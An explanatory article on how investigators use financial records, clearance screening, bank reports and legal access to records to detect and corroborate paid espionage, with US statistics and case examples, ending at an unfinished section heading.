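# Financial trails and unexplained affluence in catching paid spies

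## How spies are paid and what records payment leaves

Some spies work from conviction, some from resentment and a few under blackmail, but money is the most common motive on record. A person who sells secrets has to receive the money, keep it somewhere and eventually spend it. Banks, shops, tax offices and border posts routinely record such activity for everyone. Investigators can search those records for unexplained affluence, meaning spending, assets or transfers that a person's known lawful income cannot account for.

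The handler is the person who directs and pays a spy, usually an officer of a foreign intelligence service. The recruit is the person who supplies the secrets or carries out the tasks, whether the handler sought them out or they volunteered. The sponsor is the state or organisation that provides the money.

### The five stages of a payment

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service decides to pay an analyst in a defence ministry $20,000 for a set of documents.

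An intelligence service that pays a spy probably records the withdrawal in its accounts, perhaps with a receipt that the spy signed. This record ties payer to payee more directly than any other, but it is also the hardest to get, because outsiders see it only when a defector or an informant brings it out. Some sponsors also raise money outside their official budgets. Insight Monitor's *Covert Currency*, an article from a consultancy that studies illicit finance, describes how Zimbabwe's Central Intelligence Organisation earns income from mushroom farming and diamond mining. It also recounts a whistleblower's report that the FSB, Russia's security service, used the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. Such money passes through companies and commercial banks, whose files a court may be able to obtain.

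How the handler delivers the $20,000 to the analyst largely determines what record the payment leaves. A bank transfer creates an entry at every bank it passes through, but cash handed over in a park creates none, so investigators depend on surveillance, phone data and travel records.

When a spy is paid by bank transfer, the receiving bank automatically records the payment. Cash may leave no record until the spy deposits it, and the deposit slip then shows the date, amount and account but not where the cash came from. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer whom US prosecutors charged in 2018 with conspiring to spy for China, made numerous unexplained cash deposits. Insight Monitor notes, however, that public reports give little idea of how much he was paid for his information or how.

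Storing the money can also leave records. Banks and brokers hold statements, and a bank that rents out safe-deposit boxes holds the contract and usually a log of visits. If the analyst keeps money abroad, the foreign bank has the account file, and the tax office at home either has a declaration or lacks one it should have, which is a clue. Cash in a wardrobe leaves no paperwork, but it is evidence if a search finds it.

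Spending leaves the most widely scattered records, held by organisations with no connection to espionage, such as card companies, car dealers, land registries, airlines and schools. This spending includes paying off debt. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a study for the US Defense Department, found that debt had helped lead roughly a third of known American spies to commit espionage. The first visible effect of a payment may therefore be a repaid loan, which a lender or credit bureau can see but a neighbour cannot.

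A spy paid in cash risks attracting notice when spending or depositing it. Insight Monitor points out that large cash purchases stand out in a society that uses less and less cash. Bank deposits are subject to money-laundering checks, including compulsory reports above certain sums.

### Delivery routes

Handing over cash is the old way to pay spies, and it is still common. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who sold documents to Chinese intelligence for $25,000, had $16,500 in cash after a trip to China, according to Insight Monitor. Ron Rockwell Hansen, who once worked for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, received as much as $800,000 over several years and often carried cash into the United States after trips abroad. In cases like these, border checks matter more than bank records, because customs officers may have a declaration or may find undeclared cash.

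A dead drop is a hidden place where one party leaves money or documents for the other to collect later. Because the two don't meet, no one can observe them together, but the site, the packaging and the banknotes can all become physical evidence. If a courier carries the money for the handler, there is another person who has travel records and can testify.

Some sponsors pay into an account in a foreign country. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted of concealing his ties to China, not of spying, took half of his Chinese pay in US dollars and half as deposits in Chinese bank accounts, Insight Monitor reports. A bank in the sponsor's own country has full records but little reason to share them. The sponsor may also hold the money until the recruit can leave. The CIA did this for Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer, whose escrow account held nearly $2 million, according to *The Billion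 Dollar Spy, Part II* (Jenya, 2015), a post on a language-learning blog. Soviet investigators could not have found such money in a recruit's finances or spending because he had not yet received it.

An ordinary bank transfer leaves extensive records. The sending bank, the receiving bank and often an intermediary each keep the names, amount and date, although the sender's name may belong to a front company. The issuer of a prepaid card, which holds a fixed sum and works without a bank account, logs each top-up and purchase but may know less about the user than a bank would. A recruit may be paid in several ways. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer who spied for Russia, received perhaps $144,000 between 2007 and 2011 in cash, prepaid cards and transfers from Russia.

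A newer possibility is to pay a spy wages through an online platform. A site that matches freelancers with clients, or a company that hires remote staff, keeps the contract, the messages, the login records and the details of the account that receives the pay, which is far more documentation than a dead drop leaves. But the pay looks like earned income, and the recipient may declare it for tax, so a search for wealth without a source would miss it. Investigators would find it more useful to ask who the client was and what the work was for.

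### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is digital money tracked by a network of computers instead of a bank. The network's shared list of transactions is called the public ledger, or blockchain, and for most cryptocurrencies anyone with an internet connection can read all of it. The ledger assigns funds to addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers that work like account numbers with no names attached. A wallet is a program or device that stores the secret keys for spending from one or more addresses, so one person with one wallet may control hundreds of addresses. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its price fixed, usually at one US dollar, most often by holding reserves in ordinary money or government debt. The issuer is typically a company that investigators can serve with a legal order.

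A bank that accepts cash knows who its customer is but not where the cash came from. A cryptocurrency ledger shows where funds came from, where they went, when and how much, but not the names of the people involved. To get names, investigators usually turn to a wallet on a seized phone or to an exchange, a business that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money or other cryptocurrency.

Unlike cryptocurrencies with open ledgers, Monero is designed to conceal addresses and amounts. A US Navy engineer who offered submarine secrets to a foreign country took $100,000 in Monero, in payments of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000. Insight Monitor notes that the payer was an undercover FBI team, so using Monero did not hide the payments from investigators.

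### Three uses of financial evidence

Whether following the money "works" against spies depends on what job it has to do, and there are three quite different ones.

Detecting an unknown spy is the most ambitious use of financial records. An official searches the financial data of many people, with no known leak or suspect, for someone whose finances make no sense. Inheritances, gambling wins, a spouse's business and tax evasion all produce the same pattern. Spies are so rare among employees cleared to see classified information that almost every anomaly will have some other cause.

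Narrowing a list of suspects is much easier than screening a whole workforce. Investigators already know that secrets have leaked and who had access to them, perhaps a few dozen people. They can examine each person's accounts in detail, and an odd deposit is much stronger evidence of spying in a group that probably contains a spy than in the general workforce. The inquiry that led to Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, used financial records in this way.

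Financial records need to show the least when they are used for corroboration, because a defector, an intercepted message or a search has already pointed to someone. The money then helps to prove the case or establish a motive. When a Swedish court convicted Peyman Kia, a former intelligence officer, of spying for Russia, it found that he had handled about 550,000 kronor (almost $50,000) in cash during 2016 and 2017. More than 80% of it was in US dollars, and the court considered it likely payment for classified documents, according to IBTimes' *Swedish Intel Agent Gets Life For Spying For Russia*. The court acknowledged gaps in the evidence. The cash would have proved little alone, but it supplied a plausible motive alongside the USB sticks, laptops and hard discs in evidence.

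American cases suggest that spies are rarely detected through money alone. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) counted 258 publicly reported instances of a detection method across 209 people. Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths. Financial analysis is grouped under 43 "other" instances, along with polygraph results and documents captured in Iraq. Herbig describes it as analysis of a person already under suspicion, so it helped narrow or corroborate existing suspicions. The tally may be unreliable because agencies often withhold or even doctor the story of how they caught someone.

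### How often American spies received money

All of these uses depend on there being a payment to find. The best public figures on payment come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to Moscow for almost two decades. PERSEREC researchers built a database of American spies from open sources and published four reports on it. The first was *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992). *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) updated it, and Herbig's reports of 2008 and 2017 followed.

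| Report | Period | People in the database | People with payment data | Received nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and Wiskoff, 1992 | 1945–1990 | 117 | 95 | 47 (49%) |
| Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002 | 1947–2001 | 150 | 131 | 67 (51%) |
| Herbig, 2008 | 1947–2007 | 173 | 146 | 79 (54%) |
| Herbig, 2017 | 1947–2015 | 209 | 172 | 94 (55%) |

Over the whole period, about half of the spies received nothing, and that share has hardly changed as the database has grown. A better-known figure comes from Herbig, who reported in 2008 that 80% of those who began spying since 1990 had gone unpaid. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, repeated the figure to a wider audience. The exact figure was 22 of 27 people, or 81%, compared with 34% of those who began before 1980 and 59% of those who began in the 1980s. The group since 1990 had 37 members, but payment data were missing for ten of them.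 The Associated Press (2008) more carefully reported that only five of the 37 were known to have received money.

The 2017 report revises this considerably. By then the group since 1990 had grown by 30, to 67 people. Payment data existed for 50 of them, of whom 34, or 68%, had received nothing. The number known to have taken money had risen from five to 16, even though the later report counts more leakers to the press and other offenders who would not expect a foreign paymaster. The 68% is also less certain than it looks, because Herbig's summary applies it to all 67 people. The unpaid share of the whole group could be anywhere from 51%, if all 17 people without data had received money, to 76%, if none had.

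The reasons so many people went unpaid matter more to an investigator than the percentage. Of the 94 unpaid people in the 2017 report, 46 never passed any information because the authorities intercepted them first. Another 24 acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money. Money was among the motives of about two-thirds of all 209 people, so many who hoped for payment never received any. The 2002 figures are more useful because they show that spies who succeed, the ones who most need catching, have usually had money to hide. Of the 92 people who passed information and whose payment is known, 64 (70%) had received money.

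Most paid spies received modest sums. Of the 78 in the 2017 report, 60 received less than $100,000. Four became millionaires, none of whom began spying after 1990. Insight Monitor gives an average of around $480,000 per case but doesn't state how many cases it includes, and a few very large payments can easily produce such a figure. All these amounts are rough. Wood and Wiskoff warned that a published sum is often the government's best guess at what it could prove in court, and the PERSEREC reports do not adjust for inflation. The reports also cover only people who were found out, so they may miss spies who hid their payments well.

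Money seems to motivate spies more in Western Europe than in Eastern Europe. BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026) reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 EU countries between 2008 and 2024. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex* adds that the researchers suspect there are many unreported cases. According to a secondary summary of the study by Breached.company, spies in Western Europe acted more for financial gain or out of personal dissatisfaction, while those in Eastern Europe were driven by historical and cultural ties to Russia. The same summary describes a rise in "disposable" agents, whom handlers recruit online for low-level tasks.

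Spies and saboteurs can be paid very little. China paid two US Navy sailors less than $30,000 in total, according to Court Watch's *The rabbit hole open to work for America's enemies*. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote a report on Russian sabotage, says in RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026) that recruiters work from "almost a pricing menu". A £10 payment can leave a complete bank record and still give nobody a reason to look at it.

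## Screening people with clearances for debt and unexplained wealth

In the United States, employees with security clearances agree to financial checks as a condition of access, and the checks continue for as long as they keep it. Banks and tax offices, by contrast, usually look closely at a person's finances only when something has gone wrong. The clearance checks are meant to find people who might be tempted to sell secrets, as well as those who already have.

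### Debt and affluence under Guideline F

US officials decide who may hold a clearance by weighing a person's record against 13 adjudicative guidelines, on subjects such as foreign influence, drug use and criminal conduct. Guideline F covers money. Its 2005 version lists nine conditions that could raise a concern, which the consulting firm EASI Consult (2010) set out in a white paper released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2016. Four concern debt and overspending: being unable or unwilling to pay debts, running up frivolous debts with no plan to repay them, a history of missed obligations, and consistently living beyond one's means. Four others are compulsive gambling, money troubles linked to drugs or alcohol, embezzlement and similar dishonesty, and failure to file tax returns. Only one, unexplained affluence, concerns having too much money, whether it shows in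 a person's lifestyle, a rise in net worth or money transfers. A 2017 revision kept both debt and unexplained affluence.

The guideline lists heavy debt and unexplained affluence together. To an investigator, debt is a possible motive for a crime that probably hasn't happened, while unexplained affluence may be the proceeds of a crime already committed.

Debt is also much easier to check than unexplained wealth. Lenders report missed payments to credit bureaus, courts publish judgments and bankruptcies, and tax authorities file liens. An employer can buy most of this information and set a threshold for concern. No database lists people with unexplained wealth. To find them, an investigator has to estimate what a person earns, add gifts and a spouse's income, and compare the total with what the person owns and spends. Even a real gap may be innocent, as it was for a CIA employee whose wealth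 turned out to be inherited.

Debt checks and affluence checks can give opposite results. Suppose an analyst has $20,000 in overdue loans and a handler pays her $20,000 for documents. A debt check would have flagged her before the payment, but once she repays the loans, her credit file improves and no longer gives cause for concern, even though she is now a spy. An affluence check should catch the repayment, but only if somebody asks how she could afford it on her salary.

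Officials may renew a clearance even after finding an unpaid debt. A heavily redacted chronology from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2024), the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes an FBI employee whose second periodic reinvestigation turned up a $22,062 personal loan in collection. She told the FBI she knew about the account and was working with an attorney to resolve it. The FBI renewed her clearance despite the concern and only later referred her for additional monitoring. Renewing it was not obviously careless, since many honest people have an old loan in collection and Guideline F lets officials give credit for genuine efforts to repay.

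### From periodic reviews to continuous vetting

Until recently, the government re-examined cleared employees at long intervals. A 2017 job aid listed the interval as ten years for Secret clearances and six for Top Secret. Officials had extended both because of a backlog. An employee could run up debts, sell secrets and pay off the debts between two reviews.

Congress tightened the rules after Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994 and it emerged that the CIA had failed for nearly four years to complete an inquiry into his finances. In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), Senator Dennis DeConcini presented the bill's counterintelligence provisions as a response to flaws in how that case was handled. Senator Alfonse D'Amato listed the measures in an earlier bill that the new one had largely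 absorbed. Agencies would have to tell the FBI immediately about possible leaks to a foreign power, the Attorney General could pay rewards for information about espionage, and courts could confiscate property that a spy had received for spying. The FBI could also obtain a person's credit report in an espionage investigation, but only if specific facts gave reason to believe that the person was a spy.

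That last power cannot be used for screening because it requires a suspect, so routine checks rely on consent. Under the 1995 act and Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995, cleared employees agree in writing that investigators may obtain their financial records, credit reports and travel records. Investigators may use this consent only for a recognised reason, such as credible information that the employee has excessive debts or unexplained affluence.

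The order also introduced financial disclosure forms for employees with regular access to the most sensitive material, such as the identities of covert agents and the workings of cryptographic systems. The forms also cover spouses and dependent children. Of the measures from this period, disclosure comes closest to a check on affluence because it covers assets as well as debts. A spy can leave things out, but the form records what they declared on a particular date. An investigator who later finds an undeclared account has a lead and evidence of a false statement.

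Jones explains in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for cleared workers, that a 2017 amendment to the executive order added a requirement for "continuous evaluation" alongside periodic reinvestigations. Officials then decided that enrolling someone in an approved programme of continuous vetting would also satisfy the requirement for periodic reinvestigation. Continuous vetting combines automated searches of records, including credit and criminal records, with information from the employing agency and follow-up investigation when something turns up. In principle, an official can learn of a new default within days.

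The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in the programme by January 2025, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DCSA says* (2025). ExecutiveGov reported in September 2026 that about 948,000 of those enrolled work in private industry. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, puts enrolment at 78% of the whole vetted workforce for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). Most of the people not enrolled are in positions of public trust and never see secrets.

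DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies had scheduled 7,716 of them in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 and only 73 in the third quarter of 2026. The old reviews were slow, but investigators could interview colleagues and neighbours who had noticed a new car. Automated searches don't include such interviews, so the change favours detecting debt over detecting wealth. Contractors' employees still fill in an updated questionnaire every five years.

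Jones cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, showing that the system's alerts needing review rose from roughly 30,000 per quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. She estimates from an official chart that they peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025, then fell to about 50,000 in the last quarter of that year and were at 53,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Officials have not explained the drop. At the end of 2025, the system was producing about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled.

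These figures cover every kind of concern, including arrests. The government does not publish the share that relates to money or, more narrowly, to unexplained wealth. An alert means that an official has new information to review, which may not show any wrongdoing.

Follow-up on alerts has not kept pace. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* show that the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. In September, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs, ExecutiveGov reported. The council rated progress on risk management "Poor", its second-lowest grade, and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting.

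### What a credit file leaves out

Automated credit checks were designed to help lenders judge whether a borrower will repay. A US credit report lists loans, card balances, payment history and accounts in collection. It does not list salary, savings or investments, so on its own it cannot show that someone's spending exceeds their income.

Cash is the most obvious gap in credit checks. A recruit who brings home banknotes, as Kevin Mallory did, has not borrowed money or missed a payment, so a credit bureau has nothing to record. If the recruit spends the cash on groceries and holidays, card balances may fall a little, and a lender would see that as a good sign.

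Foreign accounts are missing from credit reports too, because US credit bureaus collect data mainly from US lenders. The government depends on the employee to declare such an account or on another country's authorities to reveal it.

Wealth acquired without debt leaves the least trace. A mortgage adds a large entry to the buyer's credit file, but buying the same house outright may add none, even though it is much harder to explain on a government salary. The land registry would record the sale, but an official would have to think of comparing it with the buyer's income. Private loans can also be missing from credit files. The FBI employee's chronology includes one person's request to another for a $12,000 loan, followed by an electronic transfer. A bank records the transfer, but normally nobody reports it to a credit bureau.

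Credit monitoring therefore works reasonably well for finding employees under financial pressure but poorly for finding those a foreign service has already paid.

### Does debt predict espionage?

Screening for debt is based on the assumption that people in financial trouble are more likely to betray secrets. EASI Consult's white paper found "virtually no direct empirical evidence" on whether Guideline F, which governs millions of careers, predicts later security behaviour. The evidence was lacking because hardly anyone had studied the question directly, not because researchers had looked for a link and found none. Such research is difficult. The ideal study would record the finances of a large group of cleared employees, follow them for decades and count how many became spies. Spies are so rare that even a very large group might yield only a handful.

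EASI Consult therefore relied mostly on indirect evidence, from white-collar crime and from what psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, such as stealing from an employer. It still concluded that financial problems tend to precede security violations and similar misconduct, probably for two reasons. Debt gives people a motive to make money illegally, and people prone to financial trouble also tend to have traits, such as impulsiveness and low conscientiousness, that make misconduct more likely in any case.

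Clearing a debt honestly should make an employee less of a risk if the problem is need for money, but it changes little if the problem is temperament. The type of trouble also seems to matter. In the paper's figures, 19% to 34% of people relapsed after bankruptcy counselling, compared with 92% after treatment for compulsive gambling.

The white paper's most direct evidence on espionage comes from three studies: Stone (1992), Thompson (2003) and Herbig (2008). Herbig found that debt helped lead about a third of known American spies into espionage. This shows that debt is common among spies who were caught, but not that it is more common among spies than among their honest colleagues, because the underlying database includes only spies.

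The literature that EASI Consult reviewed also included comparisons of caught spies with similar people who had not spied, a design better suited to the question. If a third of spies had serious debts and a tenth (an invented figure) of comparable employees did, debt would be about 3.3 times as common among spies. Such a comparison describes only the spies who were caught, and it still cannot show what fraction of indebted employees will spy, because the researchers choose how many spies and non-spies to include.

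Unexplained affluence does not fit well into this research. EASI Consult classifies it as a condition whose justification depends on evidence that it predicts future violations. But a handler pays a recruit after the recruit has agreed to spy, and usually after the recruit has handed over the first documents. It would be more useful to know how often unexplained money comes from espionage, which studies of what makes people likely to offend later do not measure.

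EASI Consult also warns against reading too much into an employee's lack of debts or visible wealth, because evidence about bad financial behaviour is almost useless for predicting who will be trustworthy.

### The base rate problem

Even a much better test would be limited by how rare spies are. Nobody knows the base rate, which here means the share of cleared employees who are paid spies. The following calculation therefore uses invented numbers, except for the size of the cleared population, which is about right.

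Suppose that 4 million people hold clearances, 40 of them are paid spies, and a financial test flags half of the spies and only 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 20 spies and about 40,000 other people, so roughly one in every 2,000 people flagged would be a spy.

If checking each file took one working day, one person would need about 180 years to check them all, or nine years for each spy found. That assumes the investigator recognises each spy's file after clearing some 2,000 innocent people in a row.

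Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it flagged all 40 spies, it would still flag 40,000 innocent people. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the original test could flag only about one innocent person in 200,000. No check based on debt or spending could come near that rate, because the innocent causes of both are far more common than espionage.

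The actual rate of new alerts was 1.13 per hundred people in one quarter, close to the 1% in the example. This rate covers every kind of concern, and many alerts correctly report a debt or an arrest, so it is not an error rate. But it shows that 40,000 files is a realistic workload.

A second sign helps greatly if it is independent of the first. A sign's strength depends on how much more often it appears among spies than among others. In the example, the sign appears in 50% of spies and 1% of others, a ratio of 50 to 1, so finding it multiplies the odds that a person is a spy by 50. Those odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to 1 to 2,000. A second sign that is equally strong, and unrelated to the first among both spies and non-spies, raises them to 1 to 40.

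| Signs required | Paid spies remaining | Other employees remaining | Share who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3,999,960 | 0.001% |
| One | 20 | about 40,000 | 0.05% |
| Two | 10 | about 400 | 2.4% |
| Three | 5 | about 4 | 56% |

As the second column shows, each extra requirement removes half of the remaining spies from the list. By the time the list is short enough to justify intrusive investigation, it includes only 5 of the 40.

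Real signs are also seldom independent. Someone with unpaid loans is more likely than other people to owe tax and have overdrawn cards, for reasons unconnected with espionage. If 20% of the innocent people with the first sign also had the second, instead of 1%, the list would contain 10 spies and about 8,000 others, or one spy in roughly 800, and the second sign would have added very little. An investigator gains more by combining different kinds of records, such as unexplained deposits and searches for files unrelated to a person's job, than by combining two measures of debt.

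Starting with fewer people works better still. Suppose a secret has leaked, only 40 employees had access to it, and one of them sold it. The odds that any one of them is the spy are 1 to 39. The same mediocre financial test was nearly worthless across the whole workforce, but here a flag raises those odds to about 1.3 to 1, so the flagged person is more likely than not to be the spy.

### The Yaroch case

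A recent theft inside the FBI is a rough test of how screening performs when the sums are large. Patrick Yaroch was a supervisor in the bureau's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division. On 5 November 2026 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and money laundering, having stolen more than $2.4 million in cryptocurrency. No foreign service had paid him, and prosecutors did not charge him with espionage. But he was a cleared employee with heavy debts who suddenly had far more money than his salary could explain, which is the pattern Guideline F describes.

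Greig (2026), in *FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.4 million in crypto*, reports that Yaroch owed hundreds of thousands of dollars on credit cards, loans and cars. From December 2024 he used credentials from FBI systems to make about 100 transfers out of 79 wallets. The wallets were tied to 35 investigations, and their owners included at least two hostile states and ten crime victims. He paid off several large loans and began arranging a move to Portugal.

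Yaroch held a Top Secret clearance throughout. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, which describes the affidavit behind his arrest, reports that the government's safeguards failed to detect the theft for nearly 18 months. It came to light in late July 2026 because Yaroch confessed to a former colleague at the Justice Department and then reported himself to the FBI's security staff. According to Lyngaas's *FBI agent accused of stealing nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency*, the bureau said it acted "as soon as" it became aware of the allegations.

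Press accounts of the court papers mention no earlier alert from credit monitoring, continuous vetting or an internal audit, so probably none of these led investigators to him. It is less certain that none ever flagged him. Prosecutors did not need to mention an old credit alert to prove theft, and someone may have reviewed his debts and accepted his explanation, as the FBI did with the employee who owed $22,062.

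A credit check would have shown Yaroch's debts before he stole anything. The thefts then made his credit file look healthier as the loans disappeared. His new wealth was largely outside the credit system. Agents searching for it found more than $900,000 in a cryptocurrency lending service and $188,570 in an account at the exchange Kraken.

Some of the other signs had nothing to do with his bank balance. Rizzo (2026), in *Ex-FBI agent stole over $2 million, including crypto from crime victims*, reports that Yaroch routinely searched classified records of cases to which he was not assigned. According to TechRadar, he also broke bureau rules by not reporting trips to Germany, Portugal and Grenada in the months before his confession. Any one of these facts would probably have had an innocent explanation in most employees. An official who connected the rapid loan repayment with unexplained searches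 of files about cryptocurrency would have had a much stronger reason to look further, but his lenders held the repayment records and the FBI held the search records.

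## Bank reports, exchange identity checks and legal access to records

An American investigator who needs to combine records from several organisations, as Yaroch's case would have required, can start with reports that financial firms have already sent to the government. Searching these reports takes minutes and needs no judge's approval, but they cover only certain transactions. To see a whole account, the investigator has to get the records from the bank, and the law sets conditions on that.

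### Reports that financial firms file

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks, casinos, money transmitters and other firms to report certain transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. The report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person at the counter and identifies anyone that person is acting for, according to the Government Accountability Office audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). If the analyst in the earlier example deposits her $20,000 in one visit, the bank must file a report.

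Banks must generally file a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction of $5,000 or more looks unlawful or has no evident purpose. The report identifies the people and accounts involved, lists dates and amounts, and explains in a narrative what seemed wrong. The bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, and it is illegal to tell the customer about the report. The bank must also keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to law enforcement on request, without a subpoena. An investigator who finds a report may therefore get some of the underlying bank records straight away.

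Three other reports are relevant to espionage. Travellers must declare more than $10,000 in cash when they enter or leave the United States. Car dealers and other businesses must report cash payments above the same sum, and US taxpayers must report foreign accounts worth more than $10,000 in total. A jury convicted Charles Lieber partly for failing to report his Chinese account.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies that can search these reports with its search tool. Some federal agencies also copy the data into their own systems, where they can compare it with their own files. Together, agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches that fiscal year. A search of the Treasury's database produced three matches for Aldrich Ames.

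### Why structuring is a crime

Structuring means splitting cash transactions to keep each one below the reporting threshold. It is a federal crime if done to prevent a report, even when the money is legal. Without this offence, the people the reporting requirement is meant to catch could easily evade it.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant intended to evade the reporting requirement, but they don't have to prove where the cash came from. This is useful in an espionage case, where the cash may have come from a foreign officer beyond the court's reach, or the government may want to keep its source secret.

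Apparent structuring is also a common reason for a suspicious activity report. Many banks used to file one whenever a customer's cash transactions added up to more than $10,000, but in October 2025 FinCEN confirmed that they need not do so without evidence of intent to evade reporting requirements. This should eliminate many worthless reports, but it may also eliminate a few that would have helped an investigator who already had a suspect.

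### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

The nationwide thresholds did not change in 2025 and were still the same in mid-September 2026. The currency transaction threshold has been $10,000 since 1972. GAO calculates that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation, so the rule now covers much smaller payments than its designers intended.

Pressure to raise the threshold is growing. Bills in both houses of Congress would triple it to $30,000 and raise certain thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). FinCEN's director said in July that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering increases that would account for how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS,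 *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

Either change would make paid spies harder to notice. With a $30,000 threshold, the analyst's $20,000 deposit would no longer trigger a report. Giving weight to how long a customer has used a bank makes sense for most financial crime, but a cleared employee who starts selling secrets may well have used the same bank for twenty years.

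The Treasury has lowered reporting thresholds in a few places through temporary local orders, none of them aimed at espionage. In March 2025 it told certain money services businesses along the southwest border to report cash transactions above $200, and in September it raised that figure to $1,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025). An order covering parts of Texas and New Mexico still used the $1,000 figure in September 2026 (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). Since February 2026, financial firms have had to report certain international transactions of $3,000 or more from two Minnesota counties (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent’s Minnesota Payment Order Sends Banks Racing to Comply*, 2026).

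### Legal routes to full records

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not protect a bank's records about its customers. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The act ordinarily requires a federal agency to tell the customer which records it wants and allow time for an objection in court before the bank releases them. Telling the customer could ruin a secret inquiry, so espionage investigators rely mainly on consent and on the act's exceptions.

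The speeds below are typical, and a cooperative bank can move faster.

| Route | Standard of suspicion | Speed | Risk of alerting the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent signed for a clearance | A recognised reason, such as credible signs of unexplained affluence | Days to weeks | Low: the agency can forbid the bank to reveal the request |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official certifies a counterintelligence purpose | Weeks | Low: the FBI can usually impose secrecy |
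| Grand jury subpoena | Relevance to a criminal investigation | Weeks | Fairly low: the government need not tell the customer, and a judge can silence the bank |
| Ordinary subpoena under the 1978 act | Relevance to a legitimate inquiry | At least 10 days after serving notice, or 14 after posting it | High, unless a judge delays the notice |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must find | Days, once the evidence exists | Low at first: the customer normally gets notice within 90 days |
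| Court order for tax returns | Reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific federal crime | Weeks | Low: the judge hears only the government |
| Formal request to another country | Depends on the treaty and local law | Months, sometimes over a year | Varies: some countries notify the account holder |

The national security letter is the legal route to financial records that was designed for counterintelligence. Until 2001, the FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Congress dropped that condition in the USA PATRIOT Act, so agents can now use letters to examine people on a list of suspects and rule most of them out. In 2003, Congress extended the letters beyond banks to many other businesses, including casinos, car dealers and travel agencies. The low standard helps investigators, but it also lets the FBI read an innocent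 person's bank statements without a judge seeing the reason.

Consent is simpler, but it covers only people who have held clearances, so investigators cannot use it for an uncleared courier or a teenager whom a handler recruited online. It also lapses three years after a person's access ends.

Tax returns are harder to get than bank records, even though they are often the best evidence of a person's lawful income. Without the employee's consent, prosecutors must show a judge that they have reasonable cause and cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. Investigators may therefore get the returns late in an inquiry, after using bank records to justify the request.

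All these domestic powers work best when the investigator knows which bank to ask. Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act lets agencies ask thousands of financial institutions at once, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or recent transactions for a named person. The agency must reasonably suspect terrorism or money laundering. Money laundering law covers the proceeds of espionage, so a suspected paid spy could qualify. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. A positive response only locates the account, so the agency still needs a subpoena or similar power to obtain the statements.

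To trace money abroad, investigators often begin with an informal exchange between financial intelligence units, the national offices that collect suspicious activity reports. FinCEN, the US unit, sent 539 such requests in fiscal year 2025 and received 1,131. The replies can provide leads quickly, but evidence for a trial usually requires a formal request under a treaty. Some countries refuse to help with espionage cases because they regard spying as a political offence, and the handler's own government has a strong reason to refuse. Since 2021, US authorities have had broader powers to subpoena records held overseas by foreign banks that have accounts at American banks. The threat of losing such an account may persuade a commercial bank to comply, but probably not a bank controlled by a hostile state.

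### Identity checks at exchanges

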